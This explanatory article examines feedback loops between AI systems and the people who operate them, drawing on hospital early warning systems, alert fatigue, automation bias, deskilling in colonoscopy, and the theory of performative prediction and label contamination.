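# Feedback loops between AI systems and the people who operate them

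## The parts of the loop

A feedback loop between an AI system and its operators is a cycle in which the system's outputs change the data, settings or design that shape its later outputs. Operators are people whose job is to act on, check or approve those outputs, such as nurses, fraud analysts or programmers with coding assistants. By using a system every day, they learn which warnings to ignore and which answers to accept with little checking, and these habits affect the data engineers later use to rebuild or retune the system. Researchers have studied parts of this cycle under names including performative prediction, co-adaptation and contamination bias.

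### One turn on a hospital ward

Since 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has run an early warning system called CHARTwatch on its general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in enough detail to follow one turn of the loop.

Every hour, a script collects each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, and the model uses them to score the patient's risk of deterioration, defined here as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. The developers trained the model on admissions from 2011 to 2019. Each admission had a label, the recorded answer that a model learns from and that its developers test it against.

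When a patient's score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert, which is an output that interrupts an operator because something needs their attention, action or approval. On this ward, the system pages the phones of the medical team and the charge nurse, who runs the nursing shift. Clinicians recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one, and the developers took this into account when they chose the threshold, so the staff's tolerance for interruptions influenced the system before it was in use.

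After an alert, the ward's protocol calls for checking vital signs every four hours. A doctor may order these checks, start treatment, or decide that the alert is wrong and carry on. Dismissing an alert or rejecting a recommendation is called an override. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts with surveys and chart review. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with further clinical action.

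The hospital records the extra measurements, the treatment and the patient's outcome. Retraining CHARTwatch would mean fitting the model again on newer data, collected while the earlier version was running. The retrained model would learn from patients whose doctors and nurses had already reacted to the earlier version's alerts. Its scores would reflect those reactions as well as the patients' illnesses, and staff would react to the new scores in turn.

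On this ward, retraining has so far only been simulated. Pou-Prom and colleagues warned that retraining could create undesired feedback loops and make the model worse, because staff try to prevent the outcomes the model predicts. Three years later, Colacci and colleagues were still estimating the likely damage to advise on whether to retrain at all. Other teams have trained new versions of their models. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained a successor to eCARTv2, a deterioration score already in clinical use, on admissions from 2006 to 2022. eCARTv2 dates from 2014, so the later admissions may well include patients whose nurses were responding to its alerts.

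Another, shorter loop needs no retraining. CHARTwatch's developers gave the model the value of each vital sign and blood test, whether staff had measured it in the current six-hour window, and the hours since the previous measurement. An alert that leads nurses to measure more often therefore changes the last two inputs the same day. How much the score then changes depends on the weight the fitted model gives them.

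A loop does not always have a clean starting point. Records from before a model's launch can carry the effects of older warning systems, including simple scores that nurses add up by hand. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can produce paradoxical results when they overlook existing warning systems.

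### Who adapts to whom

People can adapt to a model that stays the same. In CHARTwatch's first months, staff took at least four sets of vital signs after 65% of alerts in an average week. By the winter of 2021–22 the figure was 74%, with no retraining in between. Pou-Prom and colleagues attributed the rise to growing familiarity with the system.

A model can also adapt to people who stay the same, as when a writing assistant learns a user's settled preferences from their corrections. Mutual adaptation is a feedback loop in which the operators' habits and the system change in response to each other.

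A feedback loop can run even if the operators' behavior never changes. Suppose that fraud analysts accept every answer a model gives, and engineers retrain the model on the accepted answers. The model's mistakes then become labels in its training data. Now suppose that the retrained model looks more accurate because the labels have come to match its answers, and that the analysts check less as a result. The analysts' habits and the model now change each other, and an experiment that holds either one fixed will miss this effect.

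Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, sketch such a case in radiology as a thought experiment. Junior doctors learn to read scans from AI annotations, senior doctors lose the skill of reading scans unaided through lack of practice, and the AI learns from both groups' confirmations. They also note that developers can update a model in days, while people take weeks, months or years to form new skills and working routines. A hospital could therefore easily install a second version before its staff had adjusted to the first.

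Evidence on mutual adaptation is thin. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that people adapted to the AI in 12, the AI adapted to people in 8, and both adapted in only 7. The other 23 used single-shot designs in which neither adapted. Only 11 of the 50 observed people and the system for longer than one episode, which is a serious limit because lost skills and gradual changes in trust show up only over time.

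The two reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so 7 in 50 doesn't estimate how common mutual adaptation is in workplaces, but it does indicate how rarely anyone has observed it. The mutual cases they describe include robots and people learning a task together, an AI mediator working with a group over several rounds, and a theoretical account of whole societies evolving alongside AI. None of these involves a hospital alert that staff have used for years. Researchers therefore get most of what they know about the loop on a ward or in a fraud office by combining studies of its separate halves and using simulation to fill the gap.

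An older review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, seems to point the other way. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) classed about 84% of its papers as two-way adaptation, but they had searched for such papers and required two-way learning for inclusion. Many of the papers are small laboratory studies, including several with a simulated restaurant waiter and 10 to 37 participants. They also found that authors used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, which makes counts like this hard to compare.

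### Five channels from habit to system

An operator's habit matters to the loop only if something carries it back into the system. Five channels can do so:

- The operator's decision becomes the label, as when an analyst marks a payment as fraud because the model suggested it and engineers then train the next model on that mark.
- The operator's action changes the outcome, so that a nurse who heads off a deterioration leaves behind the record of a patient who never deteriorated.
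- Operators choose which cases to examine, and a case that nobody examines gets no label, or a default one.
- Managers and engineers change the alert settings or the product's design because of how operators behave.
- Operators accept, edit or rate the system's outputs, and developers train on those signals.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that alter what they predict, defines three feedback loops that roughly match the first three channels. In the "model" loop, training data depend on decisions people made using earlier predictions. In the "outcome" loop, the decision changes the outcome that later enters the training data. The "sampling" loop changes how much data comes from each population, and in extreme cases a population drops out of the training data. Settings and acceptance signals need separate treatment because each can carry a habit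 into a system that has no independent record of the right answer or that nobody retrains.

One system can use several channels at once. CHARTwatch's developers trained the model to predict a set of outcomes that included transfer to palliative care. The system also emails the palliative care team a daily list of patients newly at high risk, and the team asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. If a consultation leads to a transfer, the alert has helped produce the label that would confirm it. Successful treatment has the opposite effect on the labels. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in that risk. If the alerts did prevent those deaths, the hospital's data now include patients whom the model flagged correctly but whose records look like false alarms. Retraining on both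 kinds of record would raise the scores for some patients and lower them for others, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

A model with frozen weights can still be part of a loop through the settings channel. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and freezing them means stopping training. What reaches the operator also depends on the threshold, the rules for silencing repeats and who gets the message, and people can change all of these without changing the weights. CHARTwatch already waited 48 hours before it could page staff again about the same patient. In March 2022, after feedback that a few patients were setting off a very large number of alerts, the team began to silence every alert after a patient's fifth. The same patient with the same score could now produce a page or no page, depending on a rule that came from the staff's experience of earlier pages.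 We would need to know whether staff then treated the remaining pages differently to call this mutual adaptation, but the published adherence figures end in the month the rule began.

A frozen model can also become part of a feedback loop through monitoring. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which clinicians treat patients because a model flagged them. Some of the treatment prevents the predicted outcome, so the model's measured accuracy falls even though its predictions are as good as before. A hospital that mistook this for a decline in the model might retrain or abandon it unnecessarily.

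### The arithmetic of an alert

Much of how staff come to treat an alert depends on how often it is right, and a few numbers fix that. Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. Let the model have a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it flags 80% of the patients who go on to deteriorate. Let its false positive rate be 10%, which means that it flags 10% of those who do not. It then raises 40 true alerts (80% of 50) and 95 false ones (10% of 950). The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of patients who deteriorate, the general formula is:

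positive predictive value = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*))

The share of correct alerts is low mainly because deterioration is rare. On a healthier ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same model would raise 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. Nurses on the two wards would reasonably form different opinions of the same product.

These round numbers are close to real ones. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores over 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, 4.6% of which included a deterioration. The table compares the worked example with two thresholds for eCARTv5, using rates calculated from the study's counts.

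| | Worked example | eCARTv5, threshold 97 | eCARTv5, threshold 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 9.8% | 17% |
| True alerts per 1,000 stays | 40 | 35 | 39 |
| False alerts per 1,000 stays | 95 | 94 | 165 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 27% | 19% |

Edelson and colleagues calculated the eCARTv5 scores after the fact, so no nurses were responding to these alerts, although two of the rival scores were live and may have influenced care. As the last two columns show, lowering the threshold from 97 to 94 catches 1,278 more deteriorations and flags 27,079 more stays. Just under 5% of the added alerts are correct, about the same as the share of all stays that included a deterioration. But the median warning time increases from 11 hours to 22. Whether that is worth the extra interruptions depends on how staff respond to the alerts.

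CHARTwatch's developers aimed for a positive predictive value of 40%. The system reached 31% in a silent test, before any clinician saw an alert, and 27% in use, which is nearly three false alerts for each true one. When Pou-Prom and colleagues counted only deaths and transfers to intensive care, the value instead rose from 17% to 26%, so the drop in the overall figure is weak evidence that staff rescued patients after alerts. The pandemic also reorganised the ward between the test and deployment, and the figures alone cannot separate its effect from that of staff responding to alerts.

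All of this describes the model before anyone responds. If staff act on half of the alerts for the same 1,000 patients, without regard to which are correct, they reach 20 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. The ward as a whole then has a sensitivity of 40%, even though a test of the model alone would still show 80%.

Assuming that staff choose which alerts to answer at random is pessimistic. If they answer half of 135 alerts, or about 67, a team that could tell good alerts from bad might answer all 40 true ones. A team that overrode mostly true alerts would do worse than chance. Experience can change both the share of alerts that staff answer and how well they choose among them, through alert fatigue (declining attention after many alerts that need no action) or automation bias (accepting the system's output instead of checking for oneself).

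## How people change when they work with alerts and advice

People who work with a system for months may answer fewer of its alerts, accept more of its advice unchecked, find ways around it, or lose some of the skill they would need without it. One person can change in several of these ways at once. For example, a doctor may dismiss nearly every drug warning and still accept a diagnosis from a chatbot. Many of the experiments lasted a single sitting, so they show how people react to an alert or a wrong answer, but not whether the reaction becomes a habit.

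### Responding less

One explanation of alert fatigue is that people learn how often an alert is right and respond to it about that often. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding hand-eye task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

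Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). On a hospital ward, where missing a true alert is far worse than making a wasted trip, it can make sense to answer every alert even if most are false.

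If ward staff did match, the share of deteriorating patients they reached because of an alert would be:

effective sensitivity = *s* × positive predictive value

In the worked example above, that is 80% of 30%, or 24%, so staff would reach 12 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. On the healthier ward, they would reach about 6%. Matching could also reverse the choice between the two eCARTv5 thresholds in the table. The lower threshold, 94, catches more deteriorations, but its alerts are less often correct. Staff who match their response rate to how often alerts are correct would reach 16% of deteriorating patients at the lower threshold and 21% at the higher one, 97.

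Real staff can look at the patient before deciding whether to respond to an alarm. Also, not every experiment finds that people match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes for hazards and ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different false alarm rates.

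Outside the laboratory, alert fatigue can set in slowly. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as their records system prompted them to consider patients for a clinical trial. They responded to about half of the prompts at first, and the rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. At that pace, the rate would be about 31% after 36 weeks, which fits the paper's final range of 30–40%. The physicians received only 907 prompts in total, about five each. Responses can therefore decline even when one kind of alert is rare, though other alerts in the same system may have contributed.

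Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept a smaller share of alerts as they receive more of them, whereas if they become desensitized, their acceptance of any one alert should fall over time. From 2010 to mid-2013, the 112 primary care clinicians in the study, who worked in and around New York, received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

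The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders, tracked across 46 clinicians, did not decline over time. Drug alerts were a harder test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had little room to fall.

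These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show what happens when one clinician starts to receive more reminders. Low acceptance could also cause repeat reminders as well as result from them, because an ignored reminder may well appear again at the patient's next visit.

A falling acceptance rate can look like severe alert fatigue even when staff respond as often as before for each patient. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compared 19 weeks before and 19 weeks after a hospital advisory was redesigned. The advisory fired 1.12 times per patient before the change and 4.92 times after. Staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the click rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%.

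The timing of alerts matters as well as their volume. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that measured only fatigue could therefore miss the alerts that clinicians ignore most.

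Experience can also make people more responsive, as happened with CHARTwatch at St. Michael's.

### Deferring more

Even diligent, skeptical people can show automation bias, because checking takes time, the system is usually right, and disagreeing with it can involve more work and risk than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious when the doctor believes it is a harmless cyst. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for the delay. Accepting the tool's answer may lead to an unnecessary procedure, but the doctor has less to explain.

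Deferring to a model can improve average results and still remove most of the operator's value as a check. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A doctor working alone would get 800 of those 900 right, plus 70 of the 100 that the model gets wrong, for a total of 870. If the doctor accepts the model's answer without looking in a random 80% of cases and judges the rest alone, the total rises to 894. But the doctor then corrects only 14 of the model's 100 errors instead of 70, and 80 of the errors go into the record with the doctor's approval.

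Radiologists had this problem before language models existed. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews further reading experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. It treats such results as needing confirmation, because they come from single studies or from designs with important limits. It also reports large randomized trials in which AI support improved detection in breast screening and colonoscopy, so a reader who is vulnerable to the system's errors may still do better with it overall.

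Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

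The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading one group and how much from good advice helping the other. Either way, the physicians' scores depended heavily on advice they were free to reject.

A more specific cue seems to help. The 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also had AI training, and they received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects, but the case-by-case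 rating, unlike general training, gave physicians a hint about which answers to doubt.

In other settings, experts have relied on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved. Access to the predictions did not improve their average performance, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Two readings of the same image share much of their evidence, so agreement between them should add less confidence than if they were independent.

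Sánchez reports that physicians similarly failed to benefit from GPT-4 in a trial of diagnostic reasoning. Those with access to the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access could hardly have been copying all its answers.

The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. Every piece had a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an algorithm. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A checklist showed the teachers which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

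| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Work worth 8, marked 5 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Work worth 2, marked 5 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The mark of 5 was three points off, and teachers corrected part of the error in every condition. They corrected the harsh mark less when they believed an algorithm had given it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. With the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference. A general tendency to trust machines would not predict this difference between the harsh and lenient marks.

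Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result largely to teachers seeing the algorithm as competent. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result, because teachers rated the grader only after they had revised the mark, and they rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions. The extra deference to the algorithm was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or reported high technological literacy, although some differences between these subgroups were uncertain.

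In the two language-model trials and the teacher experiment, people deferred within their first few cases, or on the only case they saw. None of the three studies could measure whether deference grows over time. After months of mostly correct advice, people might stop checking it, or they might learn where the system tends to fail. Testing this would require following the same people and recording how often they correct planted errors early and late in their use of the system.

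### Working around the system

Operators can also turn off alerts they find disruptive. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have indicated deterioration. In some cases, staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown that the burden on nurses was unsustainable. People can therefore bring a workaround from one monitoring system to the next before they have learned whether to trust the new one.

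A less visible workaround is to change what goes into the system. A nurse who learned how an extra measurement affected a patient's CHARTwatch score could take one early or delay it to get the score they wanted. A driver who learned how long a car waits before reminding them to hold the wheel could touch it just before the reminder was due, without paying any more attention to the road. Both cases are hypothetical. This should be easiest where the rule is simple, the system responds predictably and the required action takes little effort, and it could begin as soon as someone discovers the rule.

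There is much less evidence of people steering inputs in this way than of people silencing outputs. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, researchers judged 2,308 of 361,852 text responses, or about 0.6%, to be erroneous. Even if staff had typed all of these just to get past the advisory, the practice would have been rare. But the count would probably have missed plausible false entries and accurate measurements that someone took at a convenient moment.

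### Losing skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss with medical AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers where AI for detecting polyps was introduced in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors performed some examinations with it and some without. In the three months or so before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points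 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

More than the use of AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since they had stopped screening, but they were probably seeing a different mix of patients. The fall in adenoma detection remained after adjusting for age and sex, and the second group included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas. But the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

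Chance may also have contributed. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Three unusually good months are often followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI (regression to the mean). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than in unaided examinations during the same months but less than in unaided examinations before the AI arrived. If the AI helped, something else must have lowered detection while it was on. That could have been a general loss of skill or the change in patients. The difference between assisted examinations and the earlier unaided ones was not statistically significant, so this comparison can't settle the question.

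It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not explain their result, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. The same reasoning counts against rapid skill loss from AI. Attention could decline much faster. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If reduced attention is the cause, performance might recover soon after the AI is permanently removed.

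In the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
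| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found neither lasting learning nor skill loss.

This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss in every setting, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, and both are compatible with a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which would fit a loss confined to less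 serious growths.

The Norwegian design also had weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones continued to gain practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, and people who alternate between aided and unaided work may behave differently from people who have stopped using the aid. Budzyń and colleagues recommend a randomized crossover trial, which could compare these conditions directly.

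### What remains in the record

Each of these changes alters the system's records. A nurse who dismisses a correct alert without reading it may leave the same log entry as one who examined the patient and found nothing wrong. A programmer's approval looks the same whether or not the programmer read the code. A driver who touches the wheel on time appears attentive in the car's data. When a doctor misses an adenoma, the examination report lists none.

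The altered record can also make the system look better than it is. In the months after AI arrived in the Polish centers, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it, but 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier unaided work. If AI use did weaken unaided performance, a trial that compares aided and unaided examinations by the same doctors will count some of that damage as a benefit of the AI.

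## When the operator's decision becomes the training label

A company that trains a diagnostic model rarely knows every patient's true illness, so it uses the diagnoses that doctors entered. If those doctors used an earlier version of the model, some of the entries are the model's own answers that a doctor accepted. A new model trained on these records learns the earlier model's mistakes along with the doctors' knowledge.

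The number of errors that get into the labels depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure for any error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Those who had expressed skepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught errors more reliably.

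The errors that survive such a review may also do more harm than ordinary errors. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who labeled data alone made fairly random errors, while people who started from a machine's suggestions made more systematic ones. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of training cases, but a model can learn a systematic error as if it were a rule.

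### Performative prediction

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model does not affect the data it will be used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for models that do. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

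Let θ stand for the model's parameters, or weights. Let *Z* be one case together with its label, and let ℓ(*Z*; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on that case. *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and labels that arises when people use the model with parameters θ. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model helped to produce:

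θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on data from its own use would return the same model. For comparing performance, a looser definition is enough, in which further retraining no longer changes how well the model performs.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature *x* is either +1 or −1, and without the model's influence, the chance of heads would be ½ + μ*x*. The model predicts ½ + θ*x*, and its prediction shifts the real chance by a further εθ*x*. Each retraining therefore replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the first three retrainings give θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and θ eventually settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

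The model with the lowest loss has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, and differs from the stable model because a more extreme prediction also makes the coin more predictable. A low loss can therefore come from a model's influence on the results as well as from its accuracy about the world.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, γ is the loss function's minimum curvature, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. When this condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome never happens when the model gives it a probability of ½ or more and always happens when the model gives it less, so successive models alternate between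 0 and 1 forever.

The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss function, which rules out most neural networks, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that later work extended the convergence result to them. Human operators can break the other conditions. The statistics blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (Jessica, 2021) points out that a small update may conflict with what people have come to expect from the model. If they stop trusting it and decide everything themselves, a small change in parameters causes a large change in the data. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but operators' habits can change over months of working with one model.

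The doctor's case also differs from the bank's because the bank's customer really does default, whereas a wrong diagnosis changes the label but not the patient's illness. Retraining can therefore settle on a model that predicts the labels perfectly but the illnesses badly. Even in the original theory, a stable model can perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the parameters with the highest loss, when that loss accounts for the model's effect on the data.

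### A small model of adoption

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the operator takes over the model's answer. The following model is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose that every false alarm the operators accept becomes a positive label, that the next version repeats those errors, and that each update adds some fresh error of its own:

next false positive rate = *a* × current rate + *e*

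Here *a* is the adoption rate and *e* is the fresh error. In the table, the false positive rate starts at 5% and *e* is 0.05.

| Adoption rate | After 1 update | After 5 updates | After 10 updates | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10% | 10% |
| *a* = 0.9 | 9.5% | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| *a* = 1 | 10% | 30% | 55% | 100%, after 19 updates |

For adoption rates below 1, the rate settles at *e*/(1 − *a*), which has the same form as the coin's stable point. It settles at 0.10 when *a* = 0.5 and at 0.50 when *a* = 0.9. When *a* = 1, the rate climbs by 0.05 at every update until it reaches the ceiling.

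Most of the danger lies near full adoption. Halving the share of false alarms that operators reject, from 10% to 5%, doubles the stable rate from 50% to 100%. The difference is hard to detect early, because after one update the rates for *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 1 are only half a percentage point apart. At *a* = 0.9, the rate takes about seven updates to get halfway to its stable value, so a hospital that retrained once a year might see the rate drift slowly for years.

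Here, *a* applies only to cases where the model is wrong. An operator who accepts 90% of all answers but rejects most of the false alarms has a low *a*, so the loop is fairly harmless. The doctor in the earlier example, who accepted a random 80% of answers without looking, let through 86 of the model's 100 errors instead of 30. If all those errors were false alarms and *e* stayed at 0.05, the stable rate would rise from about 7% to 36%.

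### Simulations with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. They trained models to predict deaths using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. In their motivating example, doctors believe a false prediction of death and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies as a result. But the simulation only rewrites a label, so it applies equally to an operator who records the model's wrong answer as the truth.

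At each update, the current model made predictions for a new batch of patients. If it predicted death for someone who had survived, the simulation changed that patient's label to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. The researchers then updated the model on the partly false labels and reset its threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% according to the data so far. Because they had kept the true labels for other patients, they could also measure the real rate.

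Under constant trust, clinicians adopted a fixed share of the model's false alarms, between 50% and 100%. Under conditional trust, the adoption rate was 1 minus the model's latest false positive rate, so clinicians relied less on a model that raised more false alarms.

With 100% adoption, the false positive rate grew uncontrollably with the number of updates. Less trust slowed the growth considerably. A model not updated after 1997 did worse than one updated every year on true labels, but better than one updated on labels that its own errors had altered. Whether a hospital should retrain its model therefore depends on how its operators used the earlier predictions.

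Conditional trust limited the false positive rate of the XGBoost model but not of the random forest. The simulated clinicians judged each model by its false positive rate on the original training data. The random forest's threshold rose quickly, which lowered its false positive rate on those old cases, so the clinicians trusted it more even though it was doing badly on new patients.

In the small model above, setting *a* to 1 minus the current rate gives a stable rate equal to the square root of *e*, or about 22%. That is much lower than 100%, but it requires operators to know the model's real error rate.

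The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, can fail to reveal the problem. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In one experiment, Adam and colleagues repeatedly updated a logistic regression model, and its AUC stayed level while its false positive rate kept rising.

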